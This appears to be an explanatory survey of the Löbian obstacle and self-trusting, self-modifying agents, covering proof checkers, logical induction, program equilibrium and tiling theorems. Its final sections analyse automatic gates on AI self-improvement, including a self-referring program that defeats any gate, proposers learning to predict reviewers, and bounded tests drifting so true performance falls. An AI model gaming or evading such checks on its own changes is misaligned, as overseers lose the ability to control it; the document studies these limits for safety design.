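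Selector proofs could still be useful to agents with a looser rule for acting, like those Weaver describes. Peano arithmetic can't prove Goodstein's theorem, but Gadsby notes that the theorem has a selector proof in Peano arithmetic. An agent that may act once it has proved that every case of a theorem is provable could therefore use Goodstein's theorem without a stronger theory.

### Checkers that replace themselves

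Jared Davis's theorem prover Milawa, described in a 2009 dissertation at the University of Texas at Austin, changes its own reasoning in practice. It starts with a small core that checks proofs written in elementary steps. Such proofs can be enormous. A more advanced checker could accept a long series of steps at once, but a mistake in it could let through a false theorem. Milawa therefore allows a new checker to replace the old one only after the old one has accepted a proof of this statement:

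If the new checker accepts a proof of X, then □X.

Here □X means that X can be proved using the original elementary steps. Davis applied this rule repeatedly, going through a series of intermediate checkers to reach a powerful one.

The statement ends in □X, not X, so Löb's theorem is no obstacle. Unlike the parent, Milawa only needs to avoid accepting anything the original core could not have proved. If the original logic is sound, everything the new checker accepts is true.

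The guarantee depends on Milawa's logic being right about which proofs exist, which requires more than consistency but less than full soundness. A consistent but unsound theory might prove that X has an elementary proof when it has none, and the new checker could then accept X anyway.

The evidence that Milawa's theorems are true comes from another theorem prover, HOL4. Magnus Myreen and Davis later used it to prove that Milawa's logic is sound and that the program follows that logic, down to the machine code. HOL4 has a stronger logic, as Gödel's theorem requires. People who rely on this result have to trust HOL4 without a proof of the same kind.

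In practice, Milawa's rule allows any change that makes reasoning faster and forbids any that adds new conclusions, so the system can never prove anything that doesn't follow from its original axioms. This restriction is mild if the axioms already cover what the system needs to prove, and many improvements to a program just make it do the same thing faster. The rule doesn't help with changes whose benefits nobody can state as a theorem.

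AI-written mathematics avoids even this much self-reference. By 2026 AI systems were proving well-known open problems, and mathematicians accepted many of the proofs because a checker such as Lean had passed them. Lean's small core, the kernel, checks each step of a proof against fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on how the AI found the proof or whether anyone can follow it. The developer can replace the AI with a new version without proving anything about either version, because the same kernel checks every finished proof.

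People still have to trust the kernel and check that the formal statement means what they intended. A fixed checker of this kind takes little computation and works well for mathematics. It can work as well for a self-modifying agent only if somebody can state in the checker's language what makes an action safe.

### Does trust have to be proved?

People who rely on Lean believe that its rules are sound, but they didn't prove this in Lean. Morgan Rogers thinks agents should treat their own logic the same way. Rogers argues in *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* that no agent can justify its reasoning from first principles, with or without Löb's theorem. A logic only manipulates symbols, and whether its conclusions are true depends on how the symbols relate to the world. A chess program whose rules omit castling can reason flawlessly and still reach false conclusions about a real game.

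Every agent that acts on its conclusions must therefore believe, without proof, that its logic works in its surroundings. Rogers places this belief outside the logic, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply to it. An agent that trusts its own proofs because of this belief has the same reason to trust another agent's proofs in the same logic. The agent should be less than certain of the belief and revise it when conclusions turn out to be false.

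Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, asked in reply what the belief would change in the agent's program. If the agent holds the belief without using it, it reasons like Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's parent and still refuses to build the successor. If the agent does use it, the belief works like an axiom added to its logic L. The agent can then trust others that use L alone, but the obstacle still prevents it from trusting agents that use the same extended logic.

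Rogers answered that the parent only has to trust the proofs that the successor produces in L, so it doesn't matter what else the successor believes. This works for one generation, but a successor that acts only on proofs in L can't approve another successor like itself, so the answer leads back to the chain in which each theory is weaker than the last. Demski asked several times for a description of an agent that would behave differently, but Rogers did not provide one.

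Demski has the stronger argument about design, because reinterpreting a theorem doesn't change what a program does. But Rogers is right that a builder doesn't have to define trust as proven soundness. Demski later conceded that it had been a mistake to insist on a definition that makes the obstacle unavoidable.

Rogers suggests that an agent should hold its belief in its own logic tentatively and test it against experience. An agent that acts only on proofs cannot do this, because it cannot act on uncertain beliefs. Demski's later work also drops the requirement that agents act only on proofs. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches tiling results for agents that choose whichever action has the highest expected utility.

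## Agents that use probabilities or have limited computing power

Unlike Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's parent agent, real reasoners are seldom certain and have limited time and memory. Löb's theorem fails if "proved" is replaced with "highly probable". But it still holds, with small adjustments, for a reasoner that relies on proofs and can search only for short ones, so limited computing power alone is not a reason to ignore the Löbian obstacle.

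### Where Löb's proof breaks down

According to Demski and colleagues, Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. It fails if □X means not "X is provable" but "X has a probability of at least 90%", or at least any other threshold below 100%.

The sentence L in Löb's proof is then equivalent to "if L has a probability of at least 90%, then A". For the counterpart of checking from inside, a reasoner who gives X a probability of at least 90% would have to be sure that it does. A version of the liar paradox prevents any reasoner from knowing its own probabilities this exactly. It can be sure only that the probability is above some lower figure, such as 89.9% or 89.99%, which can be as close to 90% as one likes but not equal to it.

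This margin stops the proof near the end. The early steps now show only that A is true if L's probability is at least 90.1%. But L requires A to be true even if L's probability is exactly 90%, so the reasoner can't infer L, and without L it can't infer A.

A counterexample shows that no other proof could succeed either. A reasoner gives 0 = 1 a probability of about 0. If it knows roughly what its own probabilities are, it is certain that this probability is below 90%. A conditional with a false "if" part is true, so the reasoner is also certain that if 0 = 1 has a probability of at least 90%, then 0 = 1. If Löb's theorem carried over, the reasoner would have to be certain that 0 = 1.

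The probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, so if one is high, the other must be low. The same argument doesn't work for proofs. Refuting 0 = 1 doesn't guarantee that a theory never proves 0 = 1, because an inconsistent theory does both.

### Knowing one's own probabilities

The counterexample assumes a reasoner that can describe its own probabilities without contradicting itself. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed in 2013 that such a reasoner is possible. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents their result as a loophole in a theorem of Alfred Tarski's from 1936, by which no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for its own sentences. They showed that such a language can still contain a symbol P for its own probabilities, which obeys a *reflection principle*:

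If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

Here φ is any sentence, and a and b are any fractions. The P inside the last brackets is the symbol in the reasoner's own language, and every other P stands for the probabilities the reasoner actually assigns. A reasoner that gives φ a probability of 70% is therefore certain that this probability lies between 69% and 71%, and also between 69.999% and 70.001%. It need not be certain that the probability is exactly 70%.

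The liar paradox shows why the principle can't demand more. Let G be the sentence "G has a probability of less than 30%".

- If P(G) were below 30%, the reasoner would be certain of that. It would then be certain of G, so P(G) would be 100%.
- If P(G) were above 30%, the reasoner would be certain of that too. It would then be certain that G is false, so P(G) would be 0.

P(G) must therefore be exactly 30%. A reasoner that knew this would know that G is false and have to give it a probability of 0. To avoid the contradiction, the reasoner is certain only that P(G) is extremely close to 30%, and it assigns a 30% probability to P(G) being slightly below 30%.

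The principle has an odd drawback when G is instead the sentence "G has a probability of less than 100%". The same reasoning then gives P(G) = 100%, so the reasoner is certain that its probability for G is below 100%. It is also certain that the shortfall is less than 1/10, less than 1/100, and so on for every ordinary fraction. Such a shortfall is possible only if there are non-standard numbers, which are larger than every ordinary number. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that every reasoner of this kind gives a probability of zero to the standard picture of the whole numbers. Such a reasoner still gets every finite calculation right, because it is certain of everything that its theory of arithmetic proves.

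Catrin Campbell-Moore's *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (2015) gives up precise probabilities. For some sentences, the language may specify only that the probability lies between 0 and 1.

The 2013 result doesn't give a builder a usable agent, because the proof shows that suitable probabilities exist but not how to compute them. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a post that accompanied the draft, cautions that the Löbian obstacle is not resolved until somebody has a computable version and has worked through how a self-modifying agent would use it. Knowing one's own probabilities is also different from trusting them. A gambler may know exactly how confident he feels and still have no reason to think his confident guesses are usually right.

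### A market in mathematical statements

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) supplied both a computable method and a form of trust. It describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved or refuted. Standard probability theory can't do this because it requires a reasoner to be as sure of every logical consequence of its beliefs as of the beliefs themselves. Philosophers call this ability *logical omniscience*, and no computer has it. For example, if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, such a reasoner must be as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2.

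Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a probability of 70% means a price of 70 cents. Each day a slow theorem prover adds to the list of proved statements, and the reasoner sets new prices. Traders buy shares that look too cheap and sell those that look too expensive. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader whose strategy can be computed reasonably fast (in polynomial time) can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

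Under this condition, the reasoner must eventually learn any pattern that a fast program could spot, because otherwise a trader could exploit the mistake forever. A logical inductor therefore learns to give a probability of about 10% to a distant digit of π being a 7, unless there is some quick way to predict such digits. If a program prints true statements whose proofs are extremely long, the inductor learns to believe each new statement at about the time it appears, long before the theorem prover reaches it. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's conjectures after checking enough of the earlier ones.

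A logical inductor can learn to trust its own axioms in the same way. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, an inductor based on it becomes nearly certain that no contradiction has a proof of fewer than a million symbols, or a trillion, or any other limit that a program can calculate from the date. It can therefore be confident about proofs of any length it is likely to meet. It can learn the same about set theory, which is stronger. But Gödel's limit still applies to the unrestricted statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and the inductor's probability for that statement never approaches 100%.

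### How far a logical inductor trusts its later self

A reasoner can expect its future probabilities to match its current ones on average and still distrust them. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes a reasoner that gives a statement φ a probability of 50% today and is sure that tomorrow it will believe φ if φ is false and reject φ if φ is true. Its expected probability for tomorrow is also 50%, although it expects tomorrow's belief to be wrong.

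The property that a parent needs is roughly this:

probability now of φ, given that its later probability exceeds p ≥ p.

The following condition is too strong as it stands: if the reasoner learns that it will one day consider φ more than 95% likely, it should consider φ at least 95% likely now. Let φ be the sentence "my later probability for φ will be below 50%". If the reasoner learns that its later probability will be 50% or more, φ is false, so it should give φ a probability of 0 now, not 50%. The earlier self does better here because it knows exactly what the later one will believe.

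The theorem in *Logical Induction* avoids this by blurring the threshold:

Eₙ[1(φₙ) · Ind(P_f(n)(φₙ) > pₙ)] ≳ pₙ · Eₙ[Ind(P_f(n)(φₙ) > pₙ)].

Eₙ is what the reasoner expects on day n, and f(n) is some later day. The term 1(φₙ) equals 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. Ind is 0 if the later probability is at or below pₙ, rises steadily to 1 over a short interval above pₙ, and then stays at 1. Dividing both sides by the expectation on the right gives the rough version above. The sign ≳ means that any shortfall on the left shrinks to zero as n grows.

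Self-reference therefore still imposes a limit, but only on precision, which a builder can easily accept. In the register example, a parent that maximizes its expected winnings needs the successor to be right more than about 98% of the time. Suppose the successor writes its two numbers only if it is more than 99% sure of them. If the parent is an earlier version of the same logical inductor, and the guarantee already holds, the parent lets the successor act.

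The condition that the guarantee has taken hold is a serious one, because the theorem only describes what happens in the limit, over an endless series of sentences, one for each day. It doesn't establish how good the reasoner's trust will be on day 1,000 or day 1,000,000. Demski and colleagues note that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that their bounds on how fast the beliefs improve are poor, and that the algorithm is impractical. Each day it simulates a growing number of traders and searches by brute force for a set of prices that they can barely profit from.

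A possibility theorem can be as far from practice as an impossibility theorem. Nobody has worked out how much of a logical inductor's self-trust remains at realistic scale. But the theorem does show that a computable reasoner can trust its later self without contradiction, which answers the claim that Löb's theorem makes such trust impossible.

### Löb's theorem for short proofs

Limited computing power does not have the same effect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners that can use only proofs up to a certain length. Write □ₘX for "X has a proof of at most m characters". Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f(k) be a limit on length that grows with k. Then, provided that f grows fast enough:

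If T proves that □_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for every k, then T proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

Critch's proof follows Löb's but also tracks the length of proofs in characters. Joining two proofs adds a fixed number of characters. Applying a general result to a particular k adds roughly as many characters as k has digits. Proving that a proof exists can take more characters than the proof did, and how many more depends on the system. Critch expects the increase to be at most proportional to the proof's length in a system designed for easy checking. In that case, the limit f(k) only has to grow faster than the number of digits in k. The square root of k is more than enough. If k has 100 digits, writing it down takes 100 characters, while its square root is a number with about 50 digits.

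Löb's theorem therefore passes the recurrence test for agents that act on proofs, because a very similar theorem holds when proof length is limited. A parent still can't prove in general that, for every limit k, whatever its successor proves within k characters is true.

The theorem does not rule out T proving that short proofs are reliable for a single fixed limit. In principle, this can be done with a proof that checks every string of characters up to that length. But with an alphabet of 100 symbols, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 characters, which is too many for any parent to check, so it would need a shorter argument for its particular limit.

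### Programs that read each other's code

Critch wanted the theorem for a constructive purpose. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns a player one more point than cooperating, whatever the other player does, so the standard advice is to defect, even though both would do better if they both cooperated.

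Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code before choosing. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz considered a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Two copies cooperate, and neither programmer gains by switching to a different program. But adding even a comment to one copy makes both defect.

Critch's *FairBot* looks for a proof, up to k characters long, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Against a program that always cooperates, it soon finds a proof and cooperates. Two copies of FairBot also cooperate with each other if k is large enough. One would expect both to search until they reach the limit and then defect, because each seems to be waiting for a proof that the other will cooperate. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two copies would do, and none of them answered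 correctly at first.

The two copies cooperate if k is large enough. Let p(k) be the statement that they cooperate. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, both copies find it and cooperate, so p(k) is true. This implication, written □ₖp(k) → p(k), follows from the copies' code, so T can prove it for every k. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, T then proves p(k) for every sufficiently large k.

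FairBot can't be exploited as long as its proofs are reliable, because then no proof exists that a defector will cooperate. The result also extends to programs with different code, even in different programming languages, if each cooperates whenever it can find a proof of the other's cooperation within a limit that allows for the length of the other's code. As with logical induction, the guarantee holds only above some threshold, which Critch does not calculate.

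Löb's theorem therefore helps agents cooperate, even though it obstructs self-trust. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes Critch's approach as embracing the theorem rather than avoiding it, and says that such an agent belongs to a world of mathematical knowledge, unlike a person dealing with the outside world. AI systems from two different companies would rarely have each other's full code, let alone proofs about what it does.

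Switching to probabilities removes the obstacle but also endangers this kind of cooperation, as *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* points out. A result by James Payor may offer a replacement. It states that if T proves □(□X → X) → X, then T proves X. The proof is short:

1. X → (□X → X). This is true in ordinary logic, whatever X is.
2. □X → □(□X → X). This follows from line 1 by checking and joining.
3. □X → X. This combines line 2 with the assumption.
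4. □(□X → X). T has proved line 3, so by checking it proves that line 3 is provable.
5. X. This follows from line 4 and the assumption.

Payor's proof doesn't use checking from inside, the step that causes trouble for probabilities, so a probabilistic version may be possible. But joining statements that are each only probable still loses a little certainty, and a probabilistic version would have to show that these losses stay small.

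### Agents that maximize expected utility

A successor may run on different software, and a logical inductor's trust in its later beliefs doesn't settle whether it would choose to keep its own design. The 2025 theorems of Demski and colleagues address that choice. Demski and colleagues define trust between two decisions. An agent trusts a later decision-maker if it would not prefer to modify that decision-maker when given the opportunity. A property *tiles* if an agent that has it will not choose to remove it from itself or its successors. Both definitions depend on which modifications are available.

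In their model, an agent responds to each observation with an action. A *policy* is a complete list of these responses. Some actions are self-modifications, which set the agent's response to certain observations. Each self-modification has a double that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent's responses unchanged. For example, a robot might rewire its own circuits with a soldering iron, or only pretend to. The *effective policy* is the same list with every self-modification replaced by its double and the changed responses already included. It produces the same outward behaviour without any self-modification.

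The agents use *updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Such an agent chooses the response it would have wanted to commit to in advance. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 after heads. Before the toss, the expected value of a policy of paying is ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. An ordinary agent that sees heads keeps its $10, because paying can no longer win it the $100. If it could modify itself before the toss, it would make itself pay after heads, so its way of deciding doesn't tile. An updateless agent has no need to modify itself, because it already pays after heads.

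UDT 1.1, the later of the two versions of Dai's theory, compares whole policies and picks the one with the highest expected utility. The first theorem applies to this version and assumes only *policy fairness*, which means that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. A world that punishes agents for walking east is fair because they can walk another way, but a world that punishes them for being written in C++ is unfair. Some assumption like this is necessary because an unfair world could reward agents for modifying themselves.

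Any policy that includes self-modification has an effective policy that includes none and, by fairness, is worth exactly as much. Therefore, no self-modifying policy can be better than every policy without self-modification.

Demski and colleagues don't find this very satisfying, because the agent decides everything in one enormous calculation. With ten possible actions for each of 100 observations, it would have to compare 10¹⁰⁰ policies. The agent also never has to trust a decision it can't foresee.

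### The red and green buttons

The older version, UDT 1.0, chooses one response at a time and doesn't know for certain what its other responses will be. This is more realistic, but an agent using it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button. An experimenter then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time, and has it choose again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing for a mixture. It knows these rules throughout.

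Pressing green twice is best. But let q be the probability the agent assigns to its other choice being green. Pressing green is then worth $10q and pressing red is worth $5(1 − q), so the agent presses red if q is less than one third. An agent that expects its other choice to be red will therefore press red, and it can end up pressing red both times and earning less. Such an agent would choose to modify itself to press green. The problem arises only because the agent can tell the two situations apart. If the experimenter didn't reveal which choice was the second, a single response would cover both, and the agent would choose green.

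The second theorem excludes such cases by assuming *policy coordination*, which means that if some policy is at least as good as the agent's own, then each response in it, judged separately, is at least as good as the agent's own response. The button example violates this assumption because pressing green twice is the better policy, yet each green press looks worse when judged separately.

If fairness and coordination hold, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself. Suppose it did strictly prefer a self-modification after some observation. By fairness, the effective policy is worth as much as the agent's actual policy. By coordination, the effective policy's response to that observation is at least as good as the self-modification. But the effective policy contains no self-modifications, so this contradicts the strict preference.

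This proof is valid, but its conclusion depends mostly on the coordination assumption. Demski and colleagues call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable" because it amounts to the agent believing that its own decisions are good.

### Trusting a choice before making it

Their third theorem gives the agent a better reason for trust. The agent knows that its later choice will come from the same decision rule but, as the requirement named after Vernor Vinge demands, doesn't know which action it will choose. Each self-modification may change only one response and may not force further modifications.

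1. By a finer version of fairness, a self-modification is worth the same as its harmless double together with the response that it would force.
2. That combination is worth no more than the best available pair of responses.
3. The agent expects at least as much from whatever later response a calculation of the best pair will pick.
4. By a weaker coordination assumption and its knowledge of its own rule, the agent is certain that its later self will choose that response without being forced. Modifying itself therefore gains nothing.

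The weak point is the third step, which assumes what Demski and colleagues call *faith in joint argmax*. (The argmax is the option with the highest expected utility.) The agent must value its best choice at least as highly before finding it as it would after finding it. They compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what the move is. An agent that had to calculate the move to learn its value would not meet the assumption.

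All three theorems also show only that the agent has no strict preference for modifying itself, so it may still make changes about which it is indifferent. They apply equally to good and bad utility functions, so an agent with a harmful goal would have just as little reason to change. They also leave out the usual reason for modifying a real AI system, which is to make it better or faster. An agent that already makes the best choice in every situation can't improve its choices, and policy fairness excludes worlds where thinking faster or with less computation is itself an advantage. The results are therefore more useful for showing that a safeguard could last than for deciding which upgrades to accept.

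### Doing without logical omniscience

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, online by June 2026, tries to replace the chess player's impossible knowledge with learning. The paper is anonymous and seems to have attracted no published discussion, so its proofs have much less support than those of an established result.

The paper first allows the agent to undervalue its unknown best choice by some amount ε. This error passes through the rest of the argument without growing, so the agent prefers a self-modification by at most ε. The agent then faces the same decisions over and over and learns from the rewards. Let εₜ be the error in round t. The paper argues that, under its assumptions,

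(ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T)/T → 0 as T grows.

The other steps in which the agent relied on omniscience produce errors of their own, and these also shrink to zero on average.

A guarantee about an average is weak for self-modification, because an agent may need only one bad round to make a permanent change. Suppose an agent strongly prefers a disastrous change in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Those are only 20 of the first million rounds, so the average still tends to zero.

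The paper's main version also assumes that the agent's responses to different observations are independent. Without this independence, the agent can check a weaker condition for itself, but it may then settle on a policy that isn't the best overall. Alternatively, it can commit to trying every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, though ever more rarely. It doesn't have to try the self-modifications, because fairness implies that each is worth the same as its harmless double. This exploration removes the need for assumptions about how the values of different actions are related, but the rewards must still have stable averages. Exploring is also a poor plan if one of the ordinary actions is catastrophic.

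The most important remaining restriction is that the modified agent keeps the same system of beliefs. If a successor has its own system, as a new AI model with different weights does, the parent must compare two sets of probabilities, and the paper leaves this as an open question.

### What nobody has proved

Demski and colleagues expect a realistic theorem to build on logical induction, but updateless decision theory is hard to combine with it. An updateless agent acts on the commitments it would have made at the start. A logical inductor's beliefs at the start are nearly arbitrary because it has done little computation, so those commitments may be foolish. The agent needs a way to benefit from further computation without losing the advantages of early commitment.

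Another difficulty is the size of observations. For an agent with limited computing power, an observation has to include everything the agent has worked out so far, including its full list of probabilities. Each day, a logical inductor assigns probabilities to only finitely many sentences, and a sentence stating all those probabilities is far longer than any sentence on the list. The agent therefore has no probability for the observation it needs to consider. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified form of logical induction to deal with this. Demski and colleagues conjecture that, with further conditions, it would support a tiling theorem, which they expect to be more realistic than the present ones but "still woefully unrealistic".

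No theorem yet gives an agent of realistic power a reliable way to decide, by a known date and with a known chance of error, whether to trust a successor that reasons differently. Demski and colleagues suspect that even the best theorems about learning agents will keep some restrictions on self-modification. A learning agent can try a temporary change and compare the results, but it can't learn the full value of a permanent change this way, because some of the consequences will always lie in the future.

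## Can an automatic check recognize an improvement?

Most builders who let an AI system change itself use a *gate*, an automatic procedure that accepts or rejects each proposed change, rather than asking the system to prove theorems about trust. The gate may be a set of tests, a network trained to predict what people would approve of, or another AI acting as a reviewer. It is meant to recognize improvements, which the tiling theorems don't cover.

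*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and reject everything else, so every such gate gets at least one proposed change wrong. By the quantifier test, the theorem matters to a builder only if such a change is likely to come up or somebody can cause it to.

### A program that is good only if rejected

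Moser and colleagues treat an AI system as a program. A gate V takes the current program p and a proposed replacement q, and accepts or rejects the change. Each program has a *true score*, which measures how good it really is and may be impossible to compute. The change is an improvement if q has a higher true score than p. For the proof, they use a simple true score, which is 1 if the program eventually stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and 0 otherwise.

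Suppose that a perfect gate V exists.

1. Let p be a program that stops at once and outputs 0. Its true score is 0.
2. Let q be a program that runs V on the pair (p, q). If V accepts, q outputs 0. If V rejects, q outputs 1.
3. V always halts, so q does too.
4. If V accepts the change, q outputs 0 and scores no higher than p. V has accepted something that is not an improvement.
5. If V rejects the change, q outputs 1 and scores higher than p. V has rejected a real improvement.

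V is wrong in either case, so no perfect gate exists.

Step 2 requires q to refer to its own text, which Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem shows is possible. For any mechanical recipe f that turns a program e into another program f(e), some program q behaves exactly like f(q). Here f(e) is the program that runs V on (p, e) and then outputs 0 or 1 as in step 2.

The proof works for almost any true score. The score must depend only on what a program does, not on how its code is written, and some possible behaviour must score higher than another. A robot's expected reward and a chatbot's success rate on a benchmark both qualify. Moser and colleagues have formalized their main theorems in Lean.

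The theorem holds only if the gate always halts. A gate with no time limit could run q and accept it if q ever output 1. For this particular p, that gate would accept every improvement and nothing else, but it would run forever on some bad proposals.

The builder loses little when a cautious gate rejects q. The program q outputs 1, but a one-line program that does so without consulting the gate is just as good and much easier to approve. The theorem doesn't show how many useful changes a cautious gate must reject.

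### What Rice's theorem already implied

Rice's theorem concerns properties of what programs compute, such as "outputs 1 on input 0", not properties of their text, such as "has fewer than 100 lines". If some programs have a property of the first kind and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

The proof shows that an algorithm that could always decide such a property would also solve the halting problem. Suppose a program that runs forever without output lacks the property, and let G be a program that has it. (If running forever counts as having the property, the same argument works with the opposite property.) To find out whether some program M stops, we can write a new program that first runs M and then behaves like G. The new program has the property if M stops and lacks it if M runs forever, so deciding whether it has the property also decides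 whether M stops.

Once p is fixed, "scores higher than p" is a property of this kind, so Rice's theorem already rules out a perfect gate. Moser and colleagues acknowledge this and call their tools classical. They see an advantage in their proof because it constructs a program that uses the gate against itself, much as an AI system might learn to game its tests. But a well-known proof of Rice's theorem uses self-reference in the same way, so this part is less new than it may appear. Their results on searching for improvements and on time limits add more.

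### Search, chance and secrecy

A builder may need only one improvement from a list of proposals, rather than a verdict on each. Moser and colleagues show that no program can always find an improvement when the list contains one, even if the program can read the code that generates the proposals.

Suppose a perfect searcher exists. We can write a generator whose first proposal is a program q and whose other proposals are all p, the current program. We define q to run the searcher on this generator, then output 0 if the searcher chooses q and 1 otherwise. If the searcher chooses q, then q outputs 0 and is no better than p. If the searcher chooses p or reports that it found nothing, then q outputs 1 and the searcher has missed a real improvement.

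Letting the gate make random choices doesn't help. Suppose a gate tosses coins and only has to be right with a probability of at least 2/3 on every pair of programs. If it halts whatever the coins show, it has only finitely many possible runs on each pair. A program without randomness can go through all of them, about a million if the gate tosses 20 coins, and accept the change if the gate's probability of accepting is at least one half. That program would be a perfect gate, which cannot exist. Randomness helped in Ben-Or's agreement protocol because the adversary couldn't predict the next toss, but here the self-referring program only has to calculate the gate's probability of accepting.

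Hiding the gate's code stops the proposer from writing q, but q still exists, so the gate still isn't right about every program. Moser and colleagues therefore regard secrecy as a defence against a particular attacker, not a way to restore the guarantee. By the quantifier test, this defence can still be useful, because a failing case that nobody can find may never arise. But it weakens with use, because a proposer that sees which changes the gate accepts, or reads a reviewer's comments, can learn to predict the gate.

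A gate with memory can respond differently to the same proposal at different times, but in any one state it works like an ordinary gate, so some program defeats it. A team of AI reviewers has the same limitation, because a single program can simulate the whole team.

The theorem covers only programs, not human judgment, because its proof needs q to run the gate, and q cannot run a person. But people also misjudge proposed changes, and a proposer can learn what they tend to approve.

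### Tests with a time limit

Real tests have time limits. The *bounded score* is how good a system looks under a test with a fixed limit. In the simple example, it is 1 if the program outputs 1 within T steps and 0 otherwise.

Moser and colleagues describe a searcher that finds an improvement in the bounded score whenever one exists among the proposals it tests. It considers a fixed number of proposals and skips any that the generator takes too long to produce. It runs the current program and then each proposal for up to T steps, and returns the first proposal with a higher bounded score, or reports that there is none. The searcher always halts and is never wrong about the bounded scores of the proposals it tests. The limits can vary between decisions, as long as the searcher can calculate them in advance.

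The self-referring program q fails here because it is too slow. To do the opposite of what the searcher decides, q has to run the searcher, which in turn runs q. If q finished within the limit, after t steps, those steps would include the searcher's whole run, which simulates all t steps of q and does some further work. That would take more than t steps, which is a contradiction, so q must exceed the limit. Its bounded score is therefore 0, and the searcher correctly rejects it.

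Given enough time, q would detect that the searcher had not chosen it and would output 1. The searcher has therefore missed an improvement in the true score, but its guarantee covers only the bounded score. If a builder needs only that guarantee, for instance because late answers are useless, the impossibility theorem fails the goal test.

The guarantee can also cover agents that interact with their surroundings, if the numbers of actions, observations and turns are finite, each turn has a time limit, and the gate can calculate all probabilities and rewards exactly. The calculation may still be impractical, because ten possible observations per turn can produce 10²⁰ different histories after 20 turns. A real gate would have to test a sample of them and accept some statistical error.

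### Five accepted updates that make a program worse

A gate can measure the bounded score correctly every time and still let the true score fall. Moser and colleagues prove this with a sequence of programs. Suppose there are ten tasks. The true score is the number of tasks a program eventually solves, and the bounded score is the number it solves within the time limit.

The first program solves all ten tasks but takes slightly too long on each, so its true score is 10 and its bounded score is 0. The first update answers one task immediately, fails on another, and remains slow on the other eight. Each later update makes the same kind of trade.

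| Accepted updates | Solved in time | Solved too late | Failed | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts all five updates because each raises the bounded score by 1. It doesn't distinguish a task that the program solves too late from one it fails, so it doesn't detect the losses. This can happen without an adversary, since none of the programs runs the gate or tries to predict its result.

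The theorem proves only that some sequence of updates behaves this way, and Moser and colleagues constructed theirs by hand. But ordinary optimization could produce something similar, since a search that rewards only fast answers does nothing to preserve slow ones.

The remedy is to occasionally repeat the test with a longer limit. In this example, a slightly longer limit would reveal the drop from 10 to 9 after the first update. Nobody yet knows how fast this drift can grow if the proposer adapts to the schedule of longer tests.

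### Accepting only proven improvements

A gate can instead require a proof that each change is an improvement. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) presents a design for a self-modifying program that does this. A *Gödel machine* starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a proof searcher. The searcher's axioms describe the machine's hardware, code and goal, along with whatever its builder knows about its surroundings. While the problem solver works, the searcher looks for a rewrite of the machine's code and a proof that making the rewrite now has higher expected utility than continuing to search. When it finds both, the machine makes the rewrite.

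The machine might find a better rewrite later if it keeps searching, so the proof has to account for later rewrites. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is the best choice available to it, given its axioms and search method.

If its axioms are true, a Gödel machine never accepts a false improvement. But it must ignore every improvement it cannot prove, as Schmidhuber acknowledged. Moser and colleagues show that any check of this kind misses infinitely many improvements.

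1. A computer can list every pair (p, q) for which there is a proof that q improves on p, by going through all possible proofs in order.
2. No computer can list every pair for which q really does improve on p. Suppose one could, and let q be a program that outputs 1. To find the true score of any program p, run p and watch the list at the same time. Eventually either p outputs 1 or the pair (p, q) appears. This would decide for every program whether it outputs 1, which Rice's theorem rules out.
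3. If only finitely many improvements lacked a proof, somebody could add them to the first list and make it complete. Infinitely many must therefore lack one.

The quantifier test makes this result less discouraging. With this score, whenever the new program q succeeds, a record of its run proves it. So if the builder can prove that the old program p scores 0, every improvement on p has a proof. This doesn't hold for more demanding scores. If the goal is to make no mistakes on any input, for example, q's success can itself be impossible to prove.

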